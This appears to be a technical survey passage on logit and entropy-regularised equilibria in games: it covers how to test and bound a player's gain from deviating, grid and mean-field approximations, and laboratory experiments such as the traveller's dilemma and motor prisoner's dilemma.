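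The training schedule approaches a Nash equilibrium through a series of easier noisy games. In new mazes with one skilled moving obstacle and two static ones, a robot trained this way scored 0.39, compared with 0.13 for a robot trained against an adversary without the schedule. Robots trained with a static or randomly moving obstacle scored zero. The paper prints these scores with percent signs, but they are probably fractions, meaning success rates of 39% and 13%. Since training with a random obstacle alone didn't help, the benefit seems to come from the gradual increase in difficulty.

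### The retraining test

Realistic driving, few collisions and success in the mazes do not establish that the trained policies are close to an equilibrium. A program that copies recorded drivers could score well on realism even if no simulated driver responded to its costs. A small gap between a policy and its own critic does not establish closeness to an equilibrium either, because the critic's estimates of the game may be wrong.

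A direct test of an approximate equilibrium is to fix all the other players' policies, retrain one player, and measure how much it gains. The tester should repeat this for every player and evaluate the old and new policies on the same fresh starting states. Pham and colleagues retrained one driver at a time for 10,000 steps and found an average gain of 0.031. Training for 50,000 steps raised it to 0.038, and a more exhaustive search on 100 scenes found 0.048. Retraining can miss the best response, so a small gain may only mean that the search was weak. The tester should also compare each gain with the player's total cost.

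In these runs, however, the retrained driver had no entropy term, so the gain measures distance from a Nash equilibrium. A perfect logit equilibrium should fail that test, because its players make mistakes that a perfect optimiser would avoid. To test for the entropy version, the tester has to subtract $\tau$ times the entropy from the player's cost both before and after retraining. The go-or-yield game at $\tau=1$ shows the difference:

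| Both drivers go | Gain without entropy | Gain with entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 27% of the time (logit equilibrium) | 0.27 | 0 |
| 18% of the time (Nash equilibrium) | 0 | 0.22 |

In games with several steps, the errors version needs a different test because its players do not minimise a single total that includes entropy. The tester can fix all the policies, including the player's own later ones, and estimate the expected cost of each current action by simulation. The player's action probabilities should match the logit rule for those costs.

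The entropy test also works on the output of the iterative method, and it can reveal a missing mode. In the one-step game of So and colleagues, the method gives player 2 a single normal distribution near 0.73. If retraining allows a policy with two modes, player 2 gains about 0.45 at $\tau=1$ by restoring the missing one. Retraining that starts from the old policy and allows only one normal distribution will find almost no gain, so the tester should use several starting points and a more flexible policy than the one under test.

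## Measuring the distance from Nash equilibrium and the error of approximation

Retraining a player gives only a lower bound on what it could gain by optimising exactly. Theory also gives upper bounds for logit equilibria and the exact gain in LQG games. If no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$, measured without entropy terms, the noisy equilibrium is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

### The gain in a one-shot game

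With $n$ actions, the logit probabilities $p$ maximise expected payoff plus $\tau$ times entropy. On this measure they do at least as well as always choosing the best action, which has zero entropy:

$$\max_a u(a)\;\le\;\sum_a p(a)\,u(a)+\tau\,\mathcal H(p)\;\le\;\sum_a p(a)\,u(a)+\tau\log n .$$

The player can therefore gain at most $\tau\log n$. In the go-or-yield game at $\tau=1$ this limit is 0.69, while the actual gain is 0.27.

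*Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* (Tatarenko and Etesami, 2025) uses the bound in reverse, seeking an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium by looking for a logit equilibrium with $\tau=\varepsilon/\log n$. All its probabilities are positive, so the equilibrium conditions become equations. Solving them is still hard in general, because a solution gives an approximate Nash equilibrium. Finding one is PPAD-hard even with two players, and no known fast method always works. The probabilities can also be very small. With ten actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the paper's lower limit on an action's probability is $10^{-11}$.

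The bound is useless for continuous actions, because $\tau\log n$ grows without limit as a grid of accelerations becomes finer. The gain can also be large. Suppose the action is a number between 0 and 1, and the payoff is 1 on an interval one millionth wide and 0 elsewhere. At $\tau=0.1$, a logit player chooses an action in that interval 2% of the time and could gain 0.98 by always choosing an action in it.

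A useful bound therefore has to limit how fast the payoff changes. Suppose it has *Lipschitz constant* $L$, meaning that moving the action by $x$ changes the payoff by at most $Lx$. Compare the logit density $p$ with a uniform density on an interval of width $w$ that contains the best action $a^*$. The uniform density has an expected payoff of at least $u(a^*)-Lw$ and an entropy of $\log w$. The entropy of $p$ is at most zero, the entropy of a uniform density on the whole range. Since $p$ maximises payoff plus $\tau$ times entropy,

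$$u(a^*)-Lw+\tau\log w\;\le\;\int p\,u\,da+\tau\,\mathcal H(p)\;\le\;\int p\,u\,da .$$

The gain is therefore at most $Lw-\tau\log w$. If $\tau\le L$, the best choice of width is $w=\tau/L$, which gives

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\tau\Big(1+\log\frac{L}{\tau}\Big).$$

At $L=1$ and $\tau=0.01$, the bound is about 0.056. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ to 0.001 reduces it to 0.0079, about a seventh of its earlier value rather than a tenth. The bound applies to equilibria as well as single decisions, because averaging over the other players' actions does not raise the Lipschitz constant.

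The bound is fairly close to the worst case. If the payoff falls with slope 1 from its peak at action 0 until it has lost 0.039, then stays flat, the gain at $\tau=0.01$ is 0.029. If it keeps falling with slope 1 across the whole range, the gain is only 0.010. With $d$ action components, each between 0 and 1, the same argument gives the bound $d\tau(1+\log(L/d\tau))$, where the payoff changes by at most $L$ times the largest change in any component. For two components, such as steering and braking, the bound at $L=1$ and $\tau=0.01$ is 0.098.

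When the payoff has a rounded peak, small errors reduce it only slightly, and the bound is much larger than the actual loss. In the Cournot game, a firm that misses its best output by $e$ loses $e^2$. At $\tau=0.02$, its expected loss is therefore the variance of its output, 0.01, while the bound is 0.10.

### The gain over many steps

In a game with $T$ steps, a player gains at most $T$ times the one-step bound by deviating, because it saves at most the one-step bound at each state it passes through. This holds for both the errors version and the entropy version, but $L$ must now bound how fast the current step's cost plus the continuation cost changes with the current action. In a discounted game without a last step, the one-step bound is divided by $1-\beta$ instead of multiplied by $T$.

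Continuation costs can be discontinuous in the state, so $L$ might not exist. Gaussian disturbances remove this problem. Suppose the action moves the next state one for one. If the continuation cost has range $R$ and the disturbance has standard deviation $\sigma$, then the expected continuation cost, as a function of the action, has a slope of at most $0.4R/\sigma$.

In LQG games actions are unbounded, so the Lipschitz bound does not apply, but completing the square gives the exact gain. Fix the other players' policies. Player $i$'s mean action is then already its best reply, and missing it by $e$ at time $t$ adds $\tfrac12e^\top M_t^ie$ to the player's expected cost. The action noise has covariance $\tau_i(M_t^i)^{-1}$, so the expected loss per step is

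$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(M_t^i\,\tau_i(M_t^i)^{-1}\big)=\tfrac12\,\tau_i d_i ,$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries and $d_i$ is the number of components in the player's action. Over the whole game,

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\tau_i\,d_i\,T}{2}.$$

The amount a player could gain by deviating does not depend on the dynamics, the costs or the disturbances. Where errors raise the cost more, the player makes smaller ones, and the two effects cancel exactly. In the three-step example, each player could gain $1.5\tau$. In an LQG model of a 63-step merge at $\tau=1$, a driver who controls only acceleration could gain 31.5 cost units, and one who also steers could gain 63. Whether these gains are large depends on the total cost of a merge, so a modeller should report both the possible gain and the total cost.

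The gain from deviating alone is only part of the cost that noise adds. In the three-step game without disturbances, starting at 3.1, each player's cost is 5.9 if both optimise perfectly. At $\tau=1$, a player's own errors add 1.5 to its cost and the other player's errors add another 0.5, so a player who alone stops making errors lowers its cost by only 1.5.

A small gain also does not imply that behaviour is close to a Nash equilibrium. If two actions differ in cost by 0.001, a player at $\tau=1$ could gain only 0.0005 by optimising, but chooses the worse action about half the time, which a perfect optimiser would never do.

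### Lowering the temperature to zero

The bound $\tau\log n$ goes to zero with the temperature, so limits of logit equilibria in finite one-shot games are Nash equilibria, as McKelvey and Palfrey showed. The Lipschitz bound implies the same for one-shot games in which each action lies in a bounded interval.

Some Nash equilibria are never reached this way. Suppose two people each decide whether to attend a meeting, and each earns 1 if both attend and 0 otherwise. Both staying at home is a Nash equilibrium, since nobody gains by attending alone. But attending is at least as good as staying at home whatever the other person does, so under the logit rule each attends at least half the time. Attending therefore earns more on average than staying at home, and the probability of attending goes to 1 as the temperature falls, already reaching 99.995% at $\tau=0.1$.

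This equilibrium depends on an exact tie, and a small change in payoffs produces a logit equilibrium close to it. At $\tau=0.01$, adding 0.06 to the payoff of staying at home creates a logit equilibrium in which each person turns up only 0.35% of the time. Solan and Solan (2019) generalize this in *Logit Equilibrium as an Approximation of Nash Equilibrium*. For a fixed number of players and actions, the *Nash graph* pairs every possible payoff table with each of its Nash equilibria. The logit graph at a given temperature does the same for logit equilibria. They prove that the logit graph is a smooth surface and conclude that it uniformly approximates the Nash graph as the temperature falls. Every Nash equilibrium therefore has a logit equilibrium near it at low temperatures, but that logit equilibrium may belong to a slightly different game.

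Their theorem is too strong because it uses the same temperature for payoffs of every size. Suppose a successful meeting is worth 200 instead of 1. At $\tau=0.01$, even a tiny chance that the other person comes makes turning up attractive, and no payoff table within 0.05 of this one has a logit equilibrium within 0.05 of both staying at home. In the proof, recovering the payoff table multiplies errors in the probabilities by the size of the payoffs. If all payoffs lie in a fixed range, the argument works and the approximation is uniform.

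In dynamic games with uncountably many states, a limit may not even exist. In *Stackelberg Stopping Games*, Zhang and Zhou (2026) study a game in which a leader announces a policy and a follower responds. Either player can end the game at each step, just as a sponsor can stop funding a project or its developer can withdraw. The leader's policy is an equilibrium if she never wants to depart from it for one step and then return to it. If the follower optimises exactly and stops at the first optimal moment, his response can jump when her policy changes slightly, and such an equilibrium may not exist.

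Zhang and Zhou add entropy to the follower's payoff only, so he responds by the logit rule while she still optimises exactly. They prove that an equilibrium then exists at every positive temperature, even with uncountably many states, if payoffs are bounded and all transitions have densities with respect to one fixed distribution. It is also an epsilon-equilibrium of the original game whenever

$$\tau<\frac{(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon}{\log 2},$$

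where $\beta$ is the follower's discount factor. This is the finite-action bound for two actions, stopping and continuing, added up over discounted steps. For $\beta=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the temperature has to be below 0.014.

With finitely many states, these equilibria have a limit as the temperature falls to zero. The limit is an exact equilibrium of the original game, though the follower may randomise when he is indifferent. With uncountably many states, the proof fails because the leader's payoff depends on products of the two players' probabilities. For example, if both players follow the earlier binary-digit policies, they both continue in half of all states, but in the apparent limit they both continue only a quarter of the time.

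A fixed positive temperature prevents this. The follower's choice in each state depends on the leader's future policy only through an average over next states, so it converges separately in every state. As the temperature falls, he reacts to ever smaller differences in value, and his choices may start to alternate wherever he is nearly indifferent. Zhang and Zhou prove that an exact equilibrium exists if, whatever the leader does, the states in which the follower is indifferent have probability zero. They leave the general case open. With simultaneous moves, an exact stationary equilibrium may not exist. Levy's example with random transitions has none, so noisy equilibria cannot converge to one there.

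### Replacing the continuum by a grid

A computer often has to replace continuous states and actions with finite lists, which adds another error. Saldi and colleagues choose finitely many states and actions so that every state and action lies within $\delta$ of a listed one. They assign each real state to the nearest listed state, which divides the state space into cells. For each listed state, the cost and the probabilities of moving to other cells are averages of the real values over its cell. They then solve this finite game for a Nash equilibrium. In the real game, players follow the policy that this equilibrium prescribes for the cell they are in.

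The construction requires bounded, continuous costs. Its basic form also requires compact state and action spaces, though the paper extends it to non-compact state spaces. Transitions must be *setwise continuous*, meaning that the probability of reaching any given set of states changes continuously with the current state and actions. This is Rieder's condition extended to changes in the state, and deterministic motion does not satisfy it. For a finite horizon, the theorem states that for every starting state and every $\varepsilon$, a fine enough grid gives an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium from that state. It gives no convergence rate, so a user cannot work out from it how fine the grid has to be.

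Setwise continuity is too weak for this theorem. The proof assumes that continuation costs converge to a fixed function of the state as the grid is refined. But they need not converge, because a grid equilibrium can favour one driver in one cell and the other driver in the next, and this alternation can continue as the cells narrow.

Suppose that one of driver 1's actions leads from a state $x>0$, with $x$ at most 1, to a next state $y$ between 0 and 1 with density proportional to $1+\cos(2\pi y/x)$, and that from $x=0$ the next state is uniformly distributed. This transition is setwise continuous, since the waves average out over any fixed set as $x$ shrinks. At the next state the drivers play the go-or-yield game. Fix a small $x>0$, let the grid cells be half as wide as its waves, and let the cell around 0 use the transition probabilities from this $x$. Suppose also that the grid equilibrium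 favours driver 1 in every cell on a crest and driver 2 in every cell in a trough. The grid game then gives driver 1 an 82% chance of moving from the cell around 0 to a favourable cell, but the true chance from state 0 is 50%. If the action's immediate payoff is 0.2 lower than that of an alternative that always leads to a uniformly distributed state, driver 1 takes the action in the grid equilibrium but could gain 0.2 by switching to the alternative. Refining the waves and the cells together never removes this error.

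The proof works if the next-state distribution changes continuously in total variation distance, which also rules out such waves. Gaussian disturbances with a continuous mean satisfy this stronger condition, so the grid method is sound for a merging model with gusts if the model also meets the conditions on costs and actions.

The theorem covers only Nash equilibria. For a finite horizon and a fixed positive temperature, the same backward argument extends to logit equilibria under the stronger condition. If the grid changes the expected cost of every action by at most $\Delta$, it changes the logit density by a factor of at most $e^{2\Delta/\tau}$. An error of 0.01 can change the density by a factor of up to 1.22 at $\tau=0.1$ and up to 7.4 at $\tau=0.01$, so a lower temperature requires a finer grid. The modeller also has to weight each action on the grid by the width of its cell, because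 an uneven grid otherwise changes the base measure.

The main practical limit is the number of combinations of state and actions. The merging game has four state variables, so using 20 values for each gives 160,000 states. With 20 accelerations per driver, there are 64 million combinations.

### Unbounded states and unknown transitions

Gaussian disturbances can push positions and speeds past any bound, so no finite list of states comes within $\delta$ of every state. Mavroforas and Roosta (2026), in *Equilibrium Learning in Unbounded Stochastic Games with Gaussian Transitions*, follow Saldi and colleagues in placing a grid on a large box and representing everything outside it by a single extra state. The box grows as the computation proceeds.

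The players also do not know the dynamics, in which the next state is a function of the current state and actions plus Gaussian noise. A central program estimates that function with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a prediction and its uncertainty. It then solves a grid version of the estimated game, lets the players act on the solution, and updates the estimate after each move. All the data come from one run without resets.

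Their error bound has two parts. Let $M$ be the largest absolute reward per step and $\beta$ the discount factor. The difference between the total reward predicted for the current policies and the true total reward of the policies they converge to is at most

$$\frac{2M}{(1-\beta)^2}\,\Delta+\frac{\sqrt2\,\beta M}{(1-\beta)^2}\,\eta .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between the current policies and their limit, and $\eta$ is the square root of the largest KL divergence between the true and estimated next-state distributions.

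For $M=1$ and $\beta=0.9$ the bound is $200\Delta+127\eta$. Suppose the state is a single number and the noise has standard deviation 0.1. To keep the second term below 0.1, the program's estimate of the mean of the next state would have to be accurate to within about 0.0001. Total rewards in such a game can range from −10 to 10, so this is a strict requirement for modest accuracy.

The result depends on $\Delta$ going to zero, which Mavroforas and Roosta assume rather than prove. When a game has several equilibria, a small change in the estimated dynamics can make the solver switch from one to another, and the policies then never settle. Mavroforas and Roosta also measure $\Delta$ and $\eta$ only on a chosen compact set of states. This is not enough, because Gaussian noise eventually carries the players out of any such set, and two policies that agree inside it can earn different rewards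 outside. The bound is correct when both quantities cover all states. Since they assume that the unknown function is bounded, a version with an extra term for leaving a large box should also work.

In a test with two players, the error in total reward fell below 0.05 after 151 moves with one type of Gaussian process and after 312 with another. Both players shared a reward, so the test shows that the program can learn the dynamics but gives little evidence about choosing between equilibria when interests conflict.

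Like the grid theorem, this one covers only Nash equilibria. A logit version could supply part of what is missing, because at a temperature high enough for the equilibrium to be unique, the policies would change gradually with the estimated dynamics instead of jumping. Nobody appears to have proved such a theorem for unbounded states.

### Replacing many players by their average

A grid becomes unmanageable with many players, since the number of joint states multiplies with each added player. Mean field methods avoid this by having each player respond only to its own state and a prescribed path for the population's average state. The path is consistent if these responses produce the same average path.

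Liu bounds what a player in a finite population could gain by abandoning such a policy, even if it could observe everyone else's state and characteristics. In this linear-quadratic model, players may differ from each other. Unlike the work on grids and Gaussian transitions, it covers noisy equilibria directly, because every player's cost includes an entropy term. With a consistent path and $N$ players whose characteristics are independent random draws, the expected gain is at most

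$$\frac{C\,(1+\tau)}{N},$$

where the constant $C$ depends on the horizon, the discount rate and the coefficients of the model, but not on $N$ or $\tau$. If the path is not consistent, the bound gains a term proportional to the squared gap between the path and the average that the responses produce.

The actual average of $N$ independently disturbed players differs from the prescribed path by a random amount whose variance is proportional to $1/N$. A player who ignores this difference chooses a slightly wrong action. With quadratic costs, the loss is proportional to the square of the error, so the average loss shrinks at the rate $1/N$.

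Liu proves that, for a given population and path, the gain is exactly linear in the temperature $\tau$. The intercept is the gain in the same game without entropy. The slope, which measures the effect of exploration, is at most of order $1/N$. It is zero if actions do not affect the size of the disturbances, because action noise then does not affect the state in Liu's model. In Liu's numerical example, the slope is about 0.00024 with 16 players and 0.00006 with 64. At $\tau=1$, the total gain falls almost exactly in proportion to $1/N$ between 16 and 128 players.

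These numbers measure the distance from a noisy equilibrium, not from a classical Nash equilibrium, because the deviating player still values entropy. A player who cared only about the original cost would reduce it by no longer randomising, and this reduction does not shrink as the population grows. In Liu's continuous-time model, action noise adds $\tau/2$ to the cost per unit of time before discounting, the counterpart of the LQG formula above. Over the example's horizon of 0.6, with a discount rate of 0.2, this adds up to about $0.28\tau$, more than a thousand times the exploration term for 16 players.

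The method also relies on independent disturbances. A shock that affects every player, such as rain on a motorway, does not average out however many players there are. The prescribed path would then have to depend on the shock, and Liu leaves that case to future work.

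## Finding where noisy and Nash predictions differ

A player who could gain little by deviating may still behave quite differently from a perfect optimiser. A modeller choosing between a noisy equilibrium and a Nash equilibrium therefore needs to find behaviour that the two predict differently. In an LQG game, both predict the same mean actions, so an experimenter who records only averages cannot tell them apart.

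### Predictions that differ

Multiplying every player's costs by ten leaves every Nash equilibrium unchanged, because each player's lowest-cost action stays the same. For a logit player, it has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten, so in an LQG game the standard deviation of each action falls by a factor of about 3.2.

An action is strictly dominated if another action is better whatever the other players do. Nobody plays such an action at a Nash equilibrium, but a logit player sometimes does, for instance by making a pointless effort at the last step of the three-step LQG game. Before attributing a dominated action to error, an experimenter has to rule out other motives, since a player may choose it out of kindness if it helps the other player.

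Noisy and Nash predictions can differ when a player's own payoffs change. In a mixed Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with two actions each, each player's mixture makes the other player indifferent. Raising a player's payoff for one action therefore changes the opponent's mixture but not the player's own. A logit player, however, chooses an action more often when its payoff rises.

When errors in one direction reduce the payoff more than equal errors in the other, a logit player's average action shifts towards the less harmful side, while a perfect optimiser stays at the best action.

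### How much gap to leave

Suppose a driver chooses a gap $g$ to another car, whose position $b$ is zero on average. A large gap wastes time and a small one is dangerous, so the cost is

$$0.1\,g+e^{-(g-b)} .$$

If the other car is always exactly at zero, the cost is lowest where $e^{-g}=0.1$, at a gap of $\log 10\approx2.30$.

Now let $b$ be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of $e^{b}$ is $e^{1/2}\approx1.65$, so the expected danger at every gap is 65% higher and the best gap rises by exactly one half, to 2.80.

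Finally, let the driver choose by the logit rule at $\tau=0.1$. The density of the gap is

$$p(g)\propto\exp\!\big(-g-10\,e^{1/2}e^{-g}\big),$$

which is a Gumbel distribution. Its peak is still at 2.80, but its mean is 0.58 higher, because a gap that is one unit too small adds 0.072 to the expected cost and one that is a unit too large adds only 0.037.

| Source of noise | Mean gap | Added by this source |
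|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | |
| Other car's position | 2.80 | 0.50 |
| Other car's position and driver's own choice | 3.38 | 0.58 |

The two effects add in this example. If the other car were fixed at zero, the driver's own noise would still add 0.58, giving a mean of 2.88.

Only the second effect always departs from exact optimisation. If gusts move the other car, a perfectly rational driver also leaves 2.80, so the extra half unit distinguishes the noisy prediction from the Nash prediction only when the other driver's noisy choices cause the variance.

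Raising all costs tenfold can distinguish whether gusts or the other driver's noise causes the variance of $b$. After the increase, the driver's own noise adds only 0.05 to the mean gap. Gusts do not depend on costs, so if they cause the variance, it stays the same and the mean gap is 2.85. If the other driver is a logit player with quadratic costs, the variance falls to 0.1 and the mean gap is 2.40. A Nash model with gusts predicts 2.80 before and after the increase, and one without gusts predicts 2.30.

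Solvers that repeat a linear-quadratic approximation miss both effects and return a gap of 2.30 at every temperature, so for this game the choice of solver matters as much as the choice of equilibrium. The behaviour also changes much more visibly than the cost. The driver's own noise raises the mean gap by a fifth but the expected cost by only 0.058, from 0.380 to 0.438.

### The traveller's dilemma

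The best-known laboratory test of these ideas is a one-shot game with nearly continuous actions. Two travellers have lost identical items, and each claims between 80 and 200 cents. Both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant also gets a reward of $R$ cents and the higher claimant pays a penalty of $R$ cents. Slightly undercutting the other claim always pays, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 80. This prediction does not depend on the size of $R$, as Vecon Lab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* (2014) points out.

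Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt ran the game in 1999 with a different value of $R$ for each group of students, who played ten rounds and changed partners between rounds. The logit equilibrium is easy to compute because the slope of a player's expected payoff at a claim $x$ is $1-F(x)-2Rf(x)$, where $F$ is the probability that the other claim is below $x$ and $f$ is its density. A slightly higher claim earns more if the other claim is higher still, but it risks turning the reward into a penalty. The last column uses a temperature of 8.3 cents, the value Capra and colleagues estimated.

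| $R$ | Nash claim | Average claim in the later rounds | Logit mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 195 | 183 |
| 10 | 80 | 186 | 174 |
| 20 | 80 | 119 | 149 |
| 25 | 80 | 138 | 133 |
| 50 | 80 | 85 | 95 |
| 80 | 80 | 81 | 88 |

With small penalties, claims settled near the opposite end of the range from the Nash prediction. A single temperature reproduces the fall from high claims to low ones, although its prediction is off by 30 cents at $R=20$. Members of a group learn from each other's claims, so a single group per penalty is weak evidence about any one row, but the trend across all six is much more convincing.

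The effect appears even without experience. *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* reports one-shot versions with claims limited to between 180 and 300. About 80% of participants claimed at least 290 in one treatment, and about 80% chose the Nash claim of 180 in another with a far larger penalty. Training in game theory doesn't remove the effect. In another version, with a maximum claim of 100, 38 of 45 game theorists claimed at least 90.

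*Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma* varies each player's penalty separately. When both penalties rise, claims drop, and the increase in a player's own penalty accounts for the whole drop. The other player's penalty matters only when the player's own is low. Logit players should respond to both penalties, but to the other player's only through the claims they expect that player to make. The result fits this prediction if players with a high penalty already claim close to the minimum and have little room to go lower.

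### Coordination and matching pennies

In the minimum-effort game, two people choose how hard to work, and each earns the lower of the two efforts minus a cost $c$ per unit of their own effort. When $c$ is between 0 and 1, any common effort level is a Nash equilibrium, so Nash equilibrium does not predict that behaviour will change with $c$ in this range.

Goeree and Holt tested this with efforts between 110 and 170. By the final rounds, average effort was 159 when $c$ was 0.25 and 126 when it was 0.75. The logit game has a single equilibrium, in which the slope of expected payoff is $1-F(x)-c$. At $\tau=8$, close to the temperature from the traveller's dilemma, the average efforts in this equilibrium are 153 and 127. Noise selects a region from the continuum of Nash equilibria because working too hard reduces a player's payoff only slightly when $c$ is low.

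*Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* also models imperfect players, but its prediction contradicts the result at low cost. In the model, people copy an opponent who earned more than they did. The one who worked less always earns more, so the whole population ends at the lowest effort whatever the value of $c$.

Matching pennies tests the effect of a player's own payoff. In the version that Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten little treasures of game theory and ten intuitive contradictions*, had people play once, the row player chooses Top or Bottom and the column player Left or Right. The row player earns 80 cents at Top-Left and Bottom-Right and 40 otherwise, and the column player earns the reverse. Both sides then split almost evenly, as the Nash equilibrium predicts. Goeree and Holt next changed only the row player's payoff at Top-Left:

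| Row's payoff at Top-Left | | Nash | Observed | Logit, $\tau=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | Top | 50% | 96% | 82% |
| | Left | 12.5% | 16% | 22% |
| 44 | Top | 50% | 8% | 36% |
| | Left | 91% | 80% | 64% |

Row players responded strongly to their own payoffs, which Nash equilibrium rules out. Logit equilibrium predicts the direction of this response but underpredicts its size if both players share a temperature. No shared temperature raises Top above about 85% in the first game or lowers it below about 35% in the second. Separate temperatures would fit either game exactly, but two free parameters can always fit two frequencies in the right region. Column players came close to the Nash prediction.

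The logit rule has done less well on the scaling test. In 2000 McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber published an experiment that quadrupled all payoffs in similar games. Behaviour hardly moved towards the Nash equilibrium, although the logit rule with a fixed temperature predicts a substantial shift. Perhaps people judge payoffs relative to the range on offer, as Luce's power rule implies. A temperature measured at one level of stakes may then be wrong at another, which is a serious problem when noise estimated in a simulator is applied to real collisions.

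### Steering a handle against resistance

People in these experiments typed numbers or picked from two options, but actions in a driving model are closer to movements. A small group of experiments uses movements directly. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009), two people sat side by side and each pushed a robot's handle forward to a wide target bar, which they could touch anywhere along its width. Each robot resisted like a spring whose stiffness depended on the sideways positions of both handles.

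The corners of this space of positions reproduced a prisoner's dilemma, with effort in place of years in prison. Moving to one side of the bar meant cooperating, and moving to the other meant defecting. Nobody told the participants about the game, and they had to discover the forces by moving. Over sets of 40 trials, all eight pairs came to favour the corner where both defect, which is the Nash equilibrium. When one person held both handles, they mostly chose the cooperative corner.

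A second task in the same work resembles an LQG game. Two players jointly moved a virtual mass, and each saw only one coordinate of its position. Braun and colleagues derived feedback policies for this task from a linear dynamical system. On average, the four pairs pulled in roughly the Nash directions, though individual pairs strayed far from them. A noisy equilibrium with the same means would also predict this, so the result supports equilibrium play but does not favour either the Nash or the noisy version.

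*Bounded rational response equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions* (Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun, 2021) describes a test that separates the noisy and Nash predictions. The experiment used three versions of the motor prisoner's dilemma with the same Nash equilibrium. Player 2 faced the same forces in all three, but the amount player 1 lost by moving away from the defecting corner differed between versions.

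Let $x$ be a player's position, from 0 at full cooperation to 1 at full defection, and let $k$ be the effort saved by moving from 0 to 1. Because the forces vary linearly between the corners, the logit density of $x$ is proportional to $e^{kx/\tau}$. Its mean is 0.66 when $k/\tau=2$ and 0.77 when $k/\tau=4$, while the Nash prediction is 1 in both cases. Player 2's behavior should not change if defecting saves the same effort whatever player 1 does.

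Both predictions held. Player 1's choices were closer to the Nash corner when deviating reduced their payoff more, and more spread out when it reduced their payoff less ($p<0.001$). Player 2 showed no significant change. Cooperating is a dominated action, so the experiment also shows that people played dominated actions more often when they lost less by doing so. Kindness is an unlikely explanation, because pairs did not cooperate jointly more often when the loss from cooperating was smaller. Instead, player 1 more often cooperated while player 2 defected.

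Player 1 rarely chose positions right at the edge, where the plain logit density is highest. Lindig-León and colleagues set the base measure to the distribution of positions at the start of each set's first trial, before players could know the forces. This improved the fit significantly. This is a good way to choose a base measure because it uses observations separate from the behaviour the model has to explain.

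Slow learning could also explain the results. Players began each set at chance, and player 1 learned more slowly when errors lowered the payoff only slightly. Most of the change came in the first ten trials, which the analysis excluded, but a simulated pair of reinforcement learners also reproduced the pattern. The simulated learners used a form of logit choice rule, so the experiment cannot show whether the players had reached an equilibrium or were still approaching one.

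In *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs* (2021), the same team warns against simplifying such data. They could tell different learning models apart by their predictions only when the analysis kept positions continuous instead of sorting movements into two categories.

### Level-k reasoning

All the noisy equilibria described so far assume that players have correct beliefs. *Level-k* models, which Rosemarie Nagel, Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson developed in the 1990s, drop that assumption but keep exact optimisation. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. Most people are thought to be at level 1 or 2.

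The model predicts the results of the experiments above surprisingly well. In the traveller's dilemma, the best reply to a uniformly random claim is $200-2R$, or 80 if that is higher. For the six penalties, this gives 190, 180, 160, 150, 100 and 80. These values are about as close to the observed averages as the logit means are, and calculating them doesn't require estimating a temperature. In the minimum-effort game, the best reply to random effort is 155 when $c=0.25$ and 125 when $c=0.75$, against observed averages of 159 and 126.

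The level-k model does better still in one-shot matching pennies. In the game with the payoff of 320, row players at levels 1 and 2 both choose Top. Column players at level 1 are indifferent, so we assume half of them choose Left, while those at level 2 expect Top and choose Right. If 32% of people are at level 1 and the rest are at level 2, the model predicts 100% Top and 16% Left, close to the observed 96% and 16%. With the payoff of 44 and the same shares, it predicts 0% Top and 84% Left, compared with the observed 8% and 80%. The model comes close to all four frequencies by fitting only the share of people at level 1, whereas no shared temperature can match them.

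Defenders of noisy equilibrium can fairly reply that the level-k model needs noise too, because exact level-k players would all make the same few claims, whereas real claims are spread out. They can also object that a level-1 player still believes others choose at random after ten rounds of evidence that they don't. Level-k reasoning is therefore most plausible when players first encounter a game, and correct beliefs once they have experience. Goeree and Holt themselves explain their one-shot results by *noisy introspection*, in which people reason about each other's reasoning with some noise at each stage.

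Giving each player a separate penalty makes the traveller's dilemma a sharper test, because a level-1 player's claim depends only on their own penalty. This prediction matches the main finding of *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*. When a player's own penalty is low, however, their claim also responds to the other player's penalty, which requires at least some players to think a step further.

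Level 0 is hard to specify in a dynamic game because the modeller would have to define a thoughtless policy for every state, and "accelerate at random" poorly describes how drivers expect each other to behave. Limited foresight may also matter more than limited depth of reasoning. *Introduction to Experimental Game Theory* describes three-period bargaining games in which the amount to divide changes between periods and people meet a new partner each time. Earlier experiments of this type had found large departures from backward induction, which some researchers attributed to people being unable to carry it out. A noisy equilibrium assumes that players can do the full calculation, including everyone's later errors.

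### M equilibrium

Goeree and Philippos Louis proposed *M equilibrium*, which relaxes both assumptions. Given their beliefs, players must choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often. Those beliefs may be wrong, but must rank the actions in the same order as correct beliefs would. M equilibrium predicts a set of possible behaviours and has no temperature to estimate.

In the matching pennies game with the payoff of 320, Top is better for the row player when the probability of Left is above 12.5%, and Right is better for the column player when the probability of Top is above 50%. If both players choose their better action more often, Top must have a probability between 50% and 100%, and Left between 12.5% and 50%. With the payoff of 44, Top must be below 50% and Left between 50% and 91%. Each observed outcome lies inside the set for its game, which covers about a fifth of all possible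 outcomes and has the Nash equilibrium at one corner.

M equilibrium succeeds here where logit equilibrium with one temperature fails, but its prediction is loose. It is equally consistent with a row player who chooses Top 55% of the time and one who chooses it 99% of the time. Gui and Taşkesen note the concern that such prediction sets may be too permissive in some applications. M equilibrium also doesn't predict how scaling payoffs changes behavior, because multiplying all payoffs by ten leaves their order unchanged.

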